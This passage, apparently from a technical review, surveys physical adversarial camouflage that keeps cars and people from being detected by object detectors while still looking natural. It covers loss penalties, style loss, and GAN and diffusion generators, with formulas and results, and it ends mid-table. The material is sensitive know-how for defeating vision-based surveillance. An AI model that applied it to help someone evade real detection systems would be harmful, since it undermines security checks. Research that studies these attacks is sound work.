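Training pushes DPA towards three things at once:

- a predicted score close to the average human rating;
- probabilities that match how the raters' votes were spread, so that a picture with votes split between 2 and 4 differs from one that everybody rated 3;
- attention to the parts of the picture that people looked at.

The third is there because ordinary networks learned to predict the ratings from irrelevant details in the background.

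DPA reached a rank correlation of 0.75 on simulated pictures. Most of the improvement over existing metrics came from PAN's data and not from DPA's design, since an older network called HyperIQA reached 0.73 once it was trained on the same pictures. Both did much worse on unfamiliar material:

| Metric | Simulated pictures | Simulated pictures, with each version left out of training in turn | Real photographs |
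|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 0.10 | 0.03 | −0.27 |
| SSIM | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| HyperIQA | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| DPA | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.43 |

The real photographs were 504 pictures of a toy vehicle with printed patterns stuck to it, taken in three places in a laboratory. The middle column matters most to anyone evaluating a new camouflage, because DPA won't have been trained on the new pattern. In that column, DPA is only moderately better than SSIM, the metric that Li and colleagues advise against. They still added DPA's score to an attack's loss, so that the optimiser would favour patterns that DPA scores as natural.

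### Multimodal models as judges

Some researchers now use an AI model that can process images to judge how natural a patch looks. *MAGIC* (2024), a system of cooperating language-model agents that designs patches, prompts a separate model to score each patch's naturalness. It counts a patch as natural if the score reaches a set threshold, and checks the attack's effect on the detector separately.

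Xie and colleagues did more to check GPT-4o's ratings against people's. They used GPT-4o to judge UYE, a camouflage that starts from the colours of its surroundings. GPT-4o and the paper's 20 volunteers rated the same pictures of seven camouflages. With a plain prompt, GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of 0.60 with the volunteers'. Instructions to find and describe the object before scoring it raised the correlation to 0.67, example pictures with scores raised it to 0.72, and the two together raised it to 0.93.

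That last correlation is uncertain because it rests on only seven pairs of averages, one pair per camouflage. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 0.99. It also comes from the best of four prompts tried on the same pictures, and Xie and colleagues don't report testing that prompt on new pictures. As a partial check, the correlation between GPT-4o and the volunteers in their later comparison of nine camouflages works out at about 0.76.

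GPT-4o also rated the worst patterns too highly. The volunteers' average ratings ranged from 1.6 to 6.3, while GPT-4o's ranged only from 3.6 to 6.8. It gave TCEGA 4.5, which the volunteers rated 2.3. An attacker who relied on its scores might think a pattern was passable when people found it glaring.

GPT-4o is a closed model, so the optimisation loop can't compute gradients through it. Xie and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o score 5,000 pictures, a dataset they call CAMO-Critic, and trained a smaller network, ResNet-101, to predict those scores. The loop can then use the smaller network to adjust the pattern towards what GPT-4o would rate highly.

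This makes GPT-4o a poor judge of the finished pattern. It gave UYE 5.9, higher than any other camouflage and higher than the 5.2 it gave the unpainted car. On photographs of a toy truck, it gave UYE 6.1 and the bare truck 4.9. An adversarial pattern is unlikely to look more natural on a vehicle than ordinary paint, so the optimiser probably found patterns that GPT-4o in particular rates highly. The volunteers rated a rival camouflage, DAC, slightly higher than UYE, by 6.1 to 6.0. They didn't rate the unpainted car, which would have been the most useful comparison.

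A second automatic measure in the same paper was less favorable to UYE. DeepGaze, a network that predicts where people will look, predicted more attention to the car with UYE (0.36) than to the unpainted car (0.24). The two results are compatible, because a pattern could be pleasant to look at and still attract the eye, but only the first supports calling the pattern "unnoticed".

### Rating a car and searching for one

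The vehicle studies so far tell people where the car is or make it obvious. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* goes furthest, by drawing a box around the vehicle. Its participants saw three edited versions and chose the one whose style best matched a reference area. When the reference was the vehicle's immediate surroundings, they chose the paper's method 53% of the time, against 37% and 10% for two rivals. When the reference was an object typical of the scene, such as a building, they chose the paper's method 85% of the time. The paper presents this as evidence of stealthiness, but the car that matches best could still be easy to see.

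Camouflage researchers in biology usually hide a target and time how long people take to find it. Troscianko, Skelhorn and Stevens (2017), in *Quantifying camouflage*, had 120 people search for triangular artificial "moths" on photographs of tree bark. A computer generated each moth from the bark behind it, with either a background-matching or a disruptive pattern. Each person did 32 searches on a touch screen, with 20 seconds for each. Overall, people failed to find the moth in only 3.5% of searches.

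The aim was to find out which measurements of a pattern predict search time. The best was a new one, which looks at each point on the moth's outline and compares edges that cut across the outline with edges that run along it:

disruption = across ÷ (across + along), averaged over the whole outline.

A high value means that false edges break up the shape. People took 4.4 seconds on average to find the most disruptive tenth of the moths and 2.0 seconds to find the least disruptive tenth. But the measure explained only about 8% of the variation in search times, slightly less than the moth's position on the screen did. An older measure of the same property, in its usual form, explained less than 0.01%.

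*Efficiency Analysis of Disruptive Color in Military Camouflage Patterns* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a search study closer to the analyst's job. Thirty-two students had 50 seconds to find and click on up to eight camouflaged vehicles in each aerial image. Half the vehicles had black patches added to their camouflage. People took 3.8 seconds longer to find the patched vehicles in woodland, but found them 3.4 seconds sooner in desert. A single naturalness score for the pattern would have hidden this reversal. The patches made no difference on grassland, because people found nearly every vehicle there. The study used only eight pairs of vehicles per background, so the exact times are uncertain, but the reversal makes sense because black patches resemble tree shadows and not pale sand.

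Search tests can also measure how quickly people locate a target separately from how quickly they identify it. In *Dissociating the effect of disruptive colouration on localisation and identification*, 25 people looked for camouflaged targets on low-contrast backgrounds. They located every type of target equally quickly but took longer to identify those whose disruptive patterns had enhanced edges.

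Observers may also improve with practice. Troscianko, Lown and colleagues (2013), in *Defeating Crypsis*, had people search for the same types of camouflage over a series of trials, because a predator often meets the same kind of prey repeatedly and can learn to find it. An analyst who has already seen one car in a particular pattern can likewise learn to find others. The rating studies of vehicle attacks don't measure this learning.

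Guo, Collins and colleagues (2022) also used a search test in their computer vision paper *GANmouflage*, to evaluate textures that hide 3D objects from people. In *A Convolutional Neural Network as a Potential Tool for Camouflage Assessment*, Van der Burg, Toet and colleagues point out that search tests take a lot of time and money, and propose replacing the human searchers with an object-detection network. That may work for conventional camouflage if the network and people struggle with the same targets, but it can't work for adversarial camouflage, because a garish car that reduced the detector's confidence to zero would count as perfectly hidden.

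Search time is of little use for judging a car at a staffed gate, because the guard sees the car immediately. To test whether a guard would react, researchers could give participants another job, such as checking passes in a video of arriving cars, and count how many stop or report the painted car. None of the studies above did this, so they offer only indirect evidence on whether an adversarial car would arouse suspicion.

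## Constraining the pattern with reference images, style and smoothness

An early remedy for garish patterns was to add penalties to the attack loss. These are extra terms that grow as the pattern moves away from something familiar. The optimisation loop then minimises

L = L_attack + λ₁P₁ + λ₂P₂ + …

where each P is a penalty and each λ is a weight that the attacker sets. Suppose one pattern has an attack loss of 0.2 and a penalty of 3, while a plainer pattern has an attack loss of 0.8 and a penalty of 1. With a weight of 0.1, the first pattern has the lower total (0.5 against 0.9). With a weight of 0.5, the plainer one does (1.3 against 1.7). A higher weight therefore gives a more familiar look but a weaker attack, and a very high weight leaves a harmless picture.

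### What the penalties measure

The simplest penalty is the distance between the texture T and a reference image T₀, such as a smiley face:

P = Σ (T − T₀)², added up over all pixels.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Dual Attention Suppression Attack*, refined this for a method called DAS. (They are a different group from the one behind FCA.) They reasoned that people recognise pictures mainly by shape, so they extracted the outlines of the reference image and made changes there more expensive:

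P = Σ [(1 + βE) × (T − T₀)]²

Here E is 1 on an outline and 0 elsewhere. With β set to 8, a change on an outline is penalized 81 times as heavily as the same change elsewhere. The program therefore makes most of its changes between the outlines, which preserves the smile.

A smoothness penalty, or total variation, adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels:

P = Σ (x_{i,j} − x_{i+1,j})² + (x_{i,j} − x_{i,j+1})²

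If black is 0 and white is 1, a sudden jump from black to white adds 1 to the smoothness penalty, while the same change in three equal steps adds only 0.33. The penalty therefore discourages speckle but allows gradual shading.

Colour penalties began as a printing aid. Eykholt and colleagues used a "non-printability score", which takes each colour in the pattern and multiplies together its distances from all the colours a printer can produce. The product is zero if the colour exactly matches any one of them. Suryanto, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *ACTIVE*, turned this into a camouflage term by replacing the printer's colours with the most common colours in the background. Their penalty is the average over all pixels of

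−log(1 − d)

where d is the distance from the pixel's colour to the nearest background colour. A pixel at a distance of 0.1 costs 0.11, while one at 0.6 costs 0.92, so the penalty falls hardest on the most out-of-place colours.

### Style loss

AdvCam, the method from *Adversarial Camouflage*, imitates the texture of a reference picture without copying the picture. Its style loss comes from neural style transfer, which repaints a photograph in the style of another picture.

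An image network first converts a picture into feature maps. Each map is a grid of numbers for how strongly one feature, such as an edge or a colour, appears at each position. The style loss then measures which features occur together. For features i and j, it multiplies their strengths at every position k and adds up the results:

G_ij = Σ_k F_ik × F_jk

The table of these sums is the Gram matrix. The style loss is the squared difference between the reference's Gram matrix and the pattern's, summed over the network's layers.

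Suppose a network computes only two features, "orange" and "rough", at four positions. The reference is a photograph of rust, in which the orange parts are also the rough parts.

| Picture | Orange at positions 1–4 | Rough at positions 1–4 | Orange × orange | Orange × rough | Rough × rough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rust photograph | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Pattern A | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
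| Pattern B | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Pattern A has rust in different places from the photograph, but its sums match, so its style loss is 0. Pattern B has as much orange and roughness as the photograph, but never in the same place, so it doesn't look like rust. Its orange × rough sum differs from the photograph's by 2 and appears twice in the matrix, so B's style loss is 2² + 2² = 8. Comparing each pattern with the photograph position by position would reverse the ranking, with a squared distance of 8 for A and 4 for B.

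Real networks have far more features per layer, and AdvCam uses all the convolutional layers. It can also add a content loss, which compares the altered object with the original at each position in the deeper layers. This helps keep the lettering on a sign readable under the stains.

### Attacks on classifiers

Eykholt and colleagues' road signs and AdvCam both target classifiers, which are easier to fool than detectors because a person or another program has already found the object and cropped the picture around it.

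Eykholt and colleagues used a mask in the shape of graffiti or stickers, rather than a penalty for failing to resemble them. The program could change the sign only inside the mask. To place it, they first ran the attack over the whole sign with a penalty that favours changing few pixels, which showed where the classifier was most vulnerable. They then put the mask over those areas and ran the attack again. The loss in this second run combined the size of the change, the non-printability score and the average classification loss over real photographs and simulated variations.

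Eykholt and colleagues photographed the altered stop signs from 15 combinations of distance and angle. Abstract black and white blocks made the classifier label the signs "Speed Limit 45" in all 15. A mask in the shape of the words "LOVE" and "HATE", which looks more like real graffiti, worked in only 10, and four of its five failures came at the closest distance, five feet. They suggest that the lettering may have covered the wrong regions of the sign. If so, imitating graffiti made the attack less reliable because a vandal's lettering doesn't match the areas where the classifier is vulnerable.

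These results came from favourable conditions. The researchers built both road-sign classifiers and cropped every photograph by hand to match the pictures used in the attack. When they cropped more randomly, the abstract blocks made one classifier misread the sign 90% of the time and give the intended wrong label 70% of the time. The other classifier misread it every time and gave the intended label 60% of the time. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) cites a test in which state-of-the-art detectors still recognised the altered signs. Eykholt and colleagues later adapted their method to fool a YOLO detector.

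AdvCam puts its adjustable weight on the attack instead of the penalties:

L = (style + content + smoothness) + λ × L_attack

In the main experiments, λ rises from 1,000 towards 10,000 until the classifier gives the wrong label. Stopping there gives roughly the weakest attack that works, which leaves more of the disguise intact. To prepare a pattern for printing, the program also rotates, resizes and recolours it and puts it on random backgrounds, then improves the attack on the variation where it does worst.

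In one demonstration, three kinds of stain on a street sign each made the classifier label it "barbershop". In another, a Pikachu logo on a jersey produced the label "Irish terrier". The classifier under attack was a separately trained copy of the network used to create the patterns, so the researchers didn't test how well the attack carries over to different networks. For the printed patterns, they describe individual successes but give no overall success rate.

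The researchers also used no stains in the study where people accepted 81% of AdvCam's pictures as natural. Instead, they took the style from another picture of the same kind of object, such as a second backpack for an attack on a backpack. They left out the 28 of 150 attacks that had failed. The result is evidence that AdvCam can hide an attack in a backpack's own texture in a digital image, but it provides little evidence about rust or logos.

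### Attacks on detectors

*Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2019) replaces the reference penalty with a fixed limit on how far each pixel can differ from a natural image. If the limit were 30 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, a pixel with a brightness of 100 in the original could range from 70 to 130, and the program would cut a value of 145 back to 130. A weighted penalty, by contrast, allows a large change wherever it helps the attack enough. The paper's method, UPC, also has a smoothness penalty.

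UPC targets Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions that might contain objects and then labels them. The attack first suppresses the proposals, then also disrupts the labels and box positions. Huang and colleagues scored only whether the detector gave the right label, ignoring how well the box fitted, so their figures aren't AP@0.5.

They tested the patterns on people's clothes and accessories in virtual scenes. The detector recognised a standing person in 98% of pictures without patterns, and in 96% when unaltered natural images covered the clothes. With adversarial patterns it recognised the person in 39% of pictures when there were three patterns and 7% when there were eight, so the drop came from the optimisation and not from the images themselves. Sitting was the hardest pose to disguise, at 46% with eight patterns, because it hid some of them.

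Huang and colleagues also tried UPC on two real cars, a Volvo XC60 and a Volkswagen Tiguan. They took 120 photographs from 8 to 12 metres away and up to 45 degrees to either side. The detector recognised the bare cars every time but the patterned cars in only 24% of photographs. It often labelled the patterned cars "bird". Wang and colleagues, who developed DAS, point out that the pattern contains obvious bird features, including a head.

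Legitimate Adversarial Patches (LAP), from 2021, uses cartoons as its reference images. Sun, Yao and colleagues (2022) explain in *Differential Evolution based Dual Adversarial Camouflage* that LAP keeps a patch's edges and texture close to those of the chosen picture. According to the survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), training has two stages, and the second turns an initial patch into one that fools the detector while still looking coherent to people. A cartoon probably makes the patch easier to disguise, because people expect bold outlines and bright, flat colours. But the patch has to appear somewhere a cartoon belongs, such as on a T-shirt or an ice-cream van.

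DAS tries to divert the attention of both networks and people. For networks, it uses an attention map, a heat map of the pixels that contribute most to a label. Different networks tend to concentrate on similar parts of an object, so Wang and colleagues expected that an attack on this shared attention would carry over to networks not used in the optimisation. For each connected hot region k, the loss divides the region's total heat G_k by the number of pixels outside it, and then averages over the K regions:

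L_attack = (1/K) Σ G_k / (N − N_k)

N is the number of pixels in the whole map, and N_k is the number in the region. The loss falls as the hot regions shrink, cool or break apart.

The half of the loss aimed at human observers is much simpler. It has only two terms, an edge-weighted distance from a smiley face and a smoothness penalty, and neither estimates where people will look. The theory is that people notice meaningless distortions more than familiar pictures, but a large smiley face on a car could easily attract attention too.

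DAS worked better on classifiers than on detectors in simulation. The accuracy of the classifier ResNet-152 fell from 74% to 32%, while the share of correct detections fell from 86% to 62% on Faster R-CNN and from 92% to 73% on YOLOv5. In 144 photographs of a painted toy car, YOLOv5 still detected the car 92% of the time.

Wang and colleagues also measured what each part of the loss contributed, using four classifiers. Their average accuracy works out at 65% for the unpainted car, 58% with only the naturalness penalties, 36% with only the attack and smoothness terms, and 39% with all the terms. Keeping the smiley face therefore weakened the attack by only about 3 points. But the naturalness penalties didn't preserve the original very well, raising SSIM, which is 1 for identical pictures, only from 0.69 to 0.76. Higher weights pushed it above 0.99, but then the attack added almost nothing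 to the effect of the smiley itself.

In the DAS paper's study of 106 people, DAS scored 60% for naturalness, against 43% for MeshAdv and 41% for UPC. Participants gave marks from 1 to 10, but the paper reports percentages, so it is unclear exactly what these figures mean. Participants also had to say what the DAS pattern depicted, and only about half got it right, which is too few for a disguise that relies on people recognising a picture.

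### ACTIVE and the cost of each penalty

ACTIVE uses penalties that favour smooth textures in the colours of the background, rather than imitating a particular picture. The result looks somewhat like graffiti. The program projects the pattern, a tile of 64 by 64 pixels, onto the vehicle from three directions, so the same tile fits different vehicles. The attack loss lowers the highest score for any kind of object, so that the detector finds nothing instead of labelling the car as something else.

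Suryanto and colleagues reran earlier patterns in their own simulation. These are the AP@0.5 scores:

| Pattern | YOLOv3, car used in the optimisation | YOLOv3, other cars | YOLOv7, other cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpainted | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| DAS | 0.89 | – | – |
| UPC | – | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Random colours | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| DTA | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| ACTIVE | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.42 |

DAS and UPC did worse than random colours. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because both cover only part of the car and UPC's patches came from an attack on a different detector. Even so, a method that barely affects YOLOv3 poses little threat, however natural it looks. Suryanto and colleagues found that reflections hid much of the DAS pattern when they rendered the car realistically. They also put ACTIVE on a 1:10 model car, where it lowered AP@0.5 from 0.91 to 0.09 on YOLOv3 and from 0.95 to 0.49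 on YOLOv7.

Turning the two penalties on and off had these effects on YOLOv3, which scored 0.93 on the unpainted car:

| Penalties used | AP@0.5 | Appearance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 | rough and brightly coloured |
| Smoothness only | 0.20 | smooth but garish |
| Background colours only | 0.24 | muted but rough |
| Both | 0.28 | smoother and softer |

Smoothness did not weaken the attack here and may have strengthened it. The supplement to *ACTIVE* reports a wider search over the two weights, in which more smoothness generally went with a stronger attack, probably because cameras lose fine pixel noise anyway. The smoothness penalty also had little effect on attack strength in FCA, so adding it seems to sacrifice almost no evasion. But smoothness does little for naturalness by itself, because a smooth pattern can still be bright pink.

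Limiting the colours improved the appearance more but weakened the attack, because it ruled out colours that would have helped. Suryanto and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between attack strength and naturalness. They judged the appearance themselves rather than testing it on other people, and concede that the texture is "still abstract".

### How a pattern can satisfy the penalties and still look odd

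A low penalty doesn't guarantee an ordinary-looking car. A car painted entirely in magenta has a smoothness penalty of zero. ACTIVE's colour penalty is also zero for a car covered in random grey, green and brown pixels, as long as those colours are common in the background.

Squared distance has a similar flaw. Making 10,000 pixels of a white door slightly greyer, by 0.1 each, adds 100 to the penalty, and so does painting a black square of 10 by 10 pixels on it. People might not notice the grey, but they would see the square. Edge weighting protects the outlines of the reference picture but doesn't stop the program from adding new shapes between them.

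Style loss doesn't account for where a texture appears. Rust usually spreads from wheel arches, door edges and chipped paint, but a perfect patch of rust in the middle of a door has the same style loss as one around the wheel. AdvCam leaves this problem to the attacker, who chooses both the area and the style by hand. Its developers hoped to automate the choice of area, but the software would also need information about where rust normally forms.

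Someone also has to choose the reference picture, and even a good picture may not suit a car. Li and colleagues' raters gave cars lower scores for carrying even harmless pictures. Sun and colleagues add that a style chosen to suit one background no longer suits the surroundings when the vehicle moves. They also argue that people can easily spot most of these patterns, even those that look natural by themselves.

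The attack can also introduce imagery of its own. Huang and colleagues ran UPC without the natural-image constraint and found that people could still relate the patterns to the attack's target label. A pattern that makes a detector report a bird may work partly by resembling one, which makes it harder to disguise as anything else.

The weights can't be compared directly across methods. DAS uses 0.00001 for classifiers, while AdvCam puts a weight in the thousands on the opposing term of its loss. For detectors, the DAS paper gives 0.001 in one place and 0.005 in another. Attackers have to tune the weights by trial and error, and may have to do so again for each new picture or detector.

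### Later methods

All six methods are now mainly of historical interest. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) uses plain black and white stickers that cause misreadings when placed at the same spot on any road sign, whereas Eykholt and colleagues computed theirs for a particular sign. The newer stickers have a high success rate, but the tests were virtual, using Street View images. *Generating Visually Realistic Adversarial Patch* (2023) introduced VRAP, which makes patches that mislead classifiers and can pass as scrawls or logos. In its examples, the altered scrawl or logo misled the classifier, but the original didn't.

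Among attacks on vehicle detectors, the newer patterns from Liang and colleagues and Lou and colleagues have probably overtaken ACTIVE, although the tests differ.

Later researchers mostly sought a natural look by changing where the pattern comes from. *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors* (2021) searches the pictures that an image generator can produce, and reports surveys in which people found its patches more realistic than earlier ones. Xie and colleagues' volunteers rated this method, called NAP, no higher than LAP. Sun and colleagues' camouflage, DAC, starts from the colours of the scene. Newer systems, including the controllable image editing in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack*, still use style loss as one component.

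## Using generative models to keep patterns natural-looking

A generative prior limits the search to pictures that an image generator can produce, whereas a penalty allows any pattern but raises the loss for strange ones. The attacker searches over the inputs to the generator, a network that turns a list of numbers into a picture, instead of over pixels. The resulting pictures usually resemble the generator's training images.

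Suppose the generator makes pictures of dogs. Changing one input might darken the coat, and changing another might turn the head. The program keeps the changes that lower the detector's score. If it adjusted pixels directly, it could also turn one ear magenta, but ordinary inputs to the generator don't produce such pictures.

Using a generative model also makes the search much smaller. The attack in *Patch of Invisibility* (2023) adjusts only 128 numbers, about a thousandth as many as a search over pixels would. That is few enough for the attacker to search without gradients. The program tries random variations, moves towards those that fool the detector best, and repeats, so it needs the detector's output but not its weights.

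A generator makes unnatural pictures from inputs unlike those used in training, and the attack may push the inputs that way if the resulting pictures fool the detector better. Several methods therefore limit how far the inputs can move.

### The Naturalistic Adversarial Patch

Early attacks of this kind used generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN has two networks trained against each other. The generator makes pictures from random numbers, and the discriminator tries to tell them from real photographs. *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection* (2022) describes TnT, an attack on classifiers. TnT's patches look like flowers because its GAN learned from pictures of flowers.

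Hu, Kung and colleagues introduced NAP, a patch that hides a person from a detector, in *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*. Their main generator, BigGAN, makes pictures of 128 by 128 pixels from 120 numbers, so the program adjusts 120 values instead of 49,152. It starts from random numbers, pastes the resulting dog onto people's clothes in photographs, and computes a loss from the strongest "person" box plus a small smoothness penalty. It then adjusts the 120 numbers and cuts any that have grown too large:

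z_i ← min(max(z_i, −τ), τ)

With a threshold τ of 2, for example, an input of 3.1 becomes 2 and an input of −0.4 stays the same. BigGAN's training inputs come from a bell curve centred on zero, so most of them are small. In more than 99% of random draws from that curve, all 120 numbers lie between −4 and 4. Hu and colleagues set τ to 50 by default, which does little to keep the search near the inputs BigGAN was trained on.

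The tests of NAP used photographs of pedestrians and treated the detector's own boxes on the unaltered pictures as correct, so AP without a patch was 1. A dog patch optimised against YOLOv4-tiny, a small version of YOLOv4, lowered that detector's AP to 0.09, while a plain grey patch lowered it to 0.65. The same dog patch lowered Faster R-CNN's AP to 0.60, and the grey patch lowered it to 0.62, so on that detector the optimisation added almost nothing to the effect of covering part of the person.

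The choice of picture also mattered. Three patches from a different GAN, which generates anime faces, scored between 0.34 and 0.40 on YOLOv4-tiny, far worse than the dog patch.

With the patch printed on a T-shirt about two metres from the camera, YOLOv4-tiny's recall fell from 100% to 24% in a laboratory and to 43% on grass. The patch was less effective when the wearer turned. *Supplemental Materials for Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors* (2021) reports outdoor recall of 51% when the wearer faced the camera and 82% when the wearer turned.

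The small search space may be part of the reason. When Hu and colleagues tested patches under a combination of distortions, including rotation, creases and blur, a patch optimised for all of them scored 0.60, hardly better than the 0.63 of a patch optimised for none (lower is better). They suggest that the GAN's range of pictures may be too limited to include one that works under every distortion. This would be a bigger problem for a car, whose camouflage has to work from all sides.

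To measure naturalness, Hu and colleagues ran two surveys of 24 people each, in which participants voted for every picture that looked natural. Among the published examples, NAP patches got between 62.5% and 75% of the possible votes, two conventional patches got 8% and 50%, and a real dog photograph got 100%. Hu and colleagues attribute the gap between their dog patches and the real photograph to the limits of current GANs, though the loose threshold may also have contributed. Participants judged the pictures in isolation, so the surveys don't measure how natural a patch looks when worn on someone's chest.

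Hu and colleagues argue that making a patch look more natural inevitably weakens the attack somewhat. Detectors learn from large numbers of photographs to ignore the distortions that commonly occur in them, so a more natural patch is closer to what the detector already handles well. This argument doesn't establish how much weaker the attack will be.

### CNCA's text prompts

Diffusion models have largely replaced GANs for generating natural-looking adversarial patterns. *Natural Adversarial Patch Generation Method Based on Latent Diffusion Model* switched to diffusion models for patches in 2023, and Lyu and colleagues did the same for whole vehicles in *CNCA*, presented at NeurIPS in 2024.

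Developers train a diffusion model by adding noise to pictures:

noisy picture = √a × picture + √(1 − a) × noise

The picture ranges from almost clean when a is close to 1 to almost pure noise when a is close to 0. The network learns to estimate the noise at every level in between. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes some of the estimated noise at each step. A text prompt, converted into lists of numbers called text features, influences every estimate and therefore the final picture. Stable Diffusion, the model that Lyu and colleagues used, works on a compressed version of the picture and expands the final result. Its training data came from a collection of billions of captioned images.

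CNCA leaves the diffusion model's weights alone and adds something to the prompt:

1. The user types a description, such as "colorful graffiti", and the model converts it into text features.
2. The program attaches an extra list of numbers, the adversarial feature, beside the text features. It works rather like an additional word in the prompt, except that its numbers needn't correspond to any real word.
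3. The diffusion model makes a texture from the combined features in 20 steps.
4. A renderer wraps the texture around a simulated Audi E-Tron. A second network adds shadows and fog, and YOLOv3 examines the picture.
5. The program works out how the loss depends on the adversarial feature, adjusts that feature, and clips each of its numbers to between −τ and τ.

The clipping works as in NAP, but applies to the adversarial feature added to the prompt. Without a limit, this feature could outweigh the text, and the texture might not resemble graffiti or any other natural image. Lyu and colleagues tried several thresholds, and people rated the textures from the loosest ones as much less natural.

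They also rearranged the flat texture image to keep as much of the bodywork connected as possible. In the ordinary layout, neighbouring body panels can be far apart, so a continuous swirl in the image ends up in pieces on the car. The new layout preserves more of the diffusion model's pattern.

### Attack strength and ratings

Lyu and colleagues optimised the texture against YOLOv3 and tested it on that detector and five others, using 8,192 simulated pictures in 16 kinds of weather. They also had 45 people, most of them unfamiliar with adversarial attacks, rate the cars from 1 ("not natural at all") to 5 ("very natural").

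| Pattern | Mean AP@0.5 over six detectors | Mean naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| Normal paint | 0.779 | 4.68 |
| DAS | 0.723 | 2.05 |
| Random camouflage | 0.678 | – |
| FCA | 0.650 | 2.11 |
| DTA | 0.541 | 1.86 |
| ACTIVE | 0.504 | 1.84 |
| CNCA | 0.495 | 2.84 |

CNCA and ACTIVE evade detectors about equally well. CNCA has a tiny overall lead, but most of it comes from one detector, YOLOF, and ACTIVE did slightly better on YOLOv3. The random camouflage accounts for about a third of CNCA's effect.

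The difference in ratings is much clearer. CNCA scored a full point higher than ACTIVE, too large a gap to attribute to chance with 45 raters. The diffusion model therefore improved the appearance without making the attack weaker than its closest rival.

But CNCA still falls far short of passing for ordinary paint. Its average score of 2.84 is below the middle of the scale and 1.84 points below the normal car's score. It closed only about a third of the gap between ACTIVE and normal paint. Some of the remaining gap may come from the style rather than the attack, since the PAN raters marked cars down even for harmless pictures. A texture generated from the same prompt without the adversarial feature would have been a useful control.

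The method takes more computation than adjusting pixels because it computes gradients through a diffusion model. Lyu and colleagues ran their experiments on a cluster with eight data-centre GPUs, and they had to tune the threshold by hand for each prompt. When they printed the camouflage for a scale-model car, it again lowered the detectors' scores.

### Which styles leave room for an attack

Lyu and colleagues made six textures from different prompts and tested each on YOLOv3, which scored 0.712 on the normal car:

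| Prompt | AP@0.5 |
|---|---|
| Yellow black graffiti | 0.479 |
| Colorful camouflage | 0.485 |
| Snake texture | 0.486 |
| Colorful graffiti | 0.508 |
| Colorful balls | 0.516 |
| Zebra stripes | 0.561 |

They conclude that prompts describing natural objects tend to give weaker attacks than abstract ones, by about 0.03 on average. They count balls, snake texture and zebra stripes as natural objects. Without the zebra stripes, the difference shrinks to 0.01. The snake texture did about as well as the best abstract prompts, so the distinction between natural and abstract doesn't explain much.

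A better explanation may be how much a style can vary and still be recognisable. Graffiti can have almost any shapes in almost any arrangement, and snakeskin comes in many colours and blotches. Zebra stripes have to be black and white, roughly parallel and similar in width, which leaves the program less to adjust. This is only a guess from six textures, and the hand-tuned thresholds could also explain some of the differences.

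All six styles are eye-catching. None of the prompts describes silver paint, a courier firm's livery or a faded work van, which would give the program even less freedom. The results suggest that an attacker can choose among several flamboyant styles with little loss of evasion, but they don't show whether the same is true of an ordinary-looking car.

### Retraining the generator

Li, Tan and colleagues (2024) describe FPA, a method that also makes vehicle textures with a diffusion network, in *Flexible Physical Camouflage Generation Based on a Differential Approach*. They are a different group from the one behind the PAN ratings. Like Lyu and colleagues, they present their work as a first for diffusion models, but FPA came out earlier in 2024.

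CNCA keeps the generator's weights fixed and searches its inputs, while FPA changes the weights to lower the attack loss. Even if FPA's network could initially make only natural pictures, changing its weights could remove that restriction. FPA therefore relies on penalties that encourage smoothness, printable colours and similarity to the background.

The background penalty pulls every pixel towards the same average colour, even though its formula includes an allowed variation. It sums (T − c + u)² + (T − c − u)² over every pixel T, where c is the average background colour and u is the allowed variation. This simplifies to 2(T − c)² + 2u², so u only adds a constant.

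The attack itself is strong. A version optimised against YOLOv5 produced these AP@0.5 scores in simulation:

| Pattern | YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpainted | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| ACTIVE | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| RAUCA, a later pixel-based pattern | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| FPA | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.32 |

FPA is far ahead of ACTIVE here, while CNCA only matched ACTIVE in Lyu and colleagues' tests. FPA is therefore probably a stronger attack than CNCA, although the two groups used different renderers and pictures. One reason may be that FPA can change the generator. Li and colleagues call its textures "more natural and legible" than those from ordinary pixel optimisation, but people wouldn't necessarily accept a sharper texture as paint.

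### Newer diffusion patches

Researchers have tried several other ways of steering a diffusion model. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, describes AdvLogo, which changes the compressed picture and part of the model's conditioning at the last step. The survey also covers *DiffPatch* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a method designed to let users customise a patch. DiffPatch starts with a picture, finds inputs from which the diffusion model would recreate it, then alters the compressed version within a mask. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack* edits a photograph of a vehicle instead of generating a texture to wrap around one.

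*Diff-NAT* (Yan, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the strongest results so far for natural-looking patches. Yan, Zou and colleagues argue that earlier methods are unnecessarily limited because they fix the subject of the patch. For example, a program that can only draw dogs will miss a bird that would fool the detector better.

Diff-NAT starts with the prompt "A high quality image of a dog" and alternates between adjusting the numbers that represent "dog" and adjusting the noise from which the picture is generated. Changing the numbers can change the kind of subject shown, while changing the noise alters the details. The method also clips the noise at a threshold of 0.2. As written, the formula would clip about 84% of the values in a fresh sample of noise, so the threshold presumably limits the change from the starting noise.

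The gain becomes clearer beside a conspicuous patch from 2019 that Hu and colleagues tested on the same pedestrian photographs. These are the AP scores:

| Patch | Optimised against | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | YOLOv4 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
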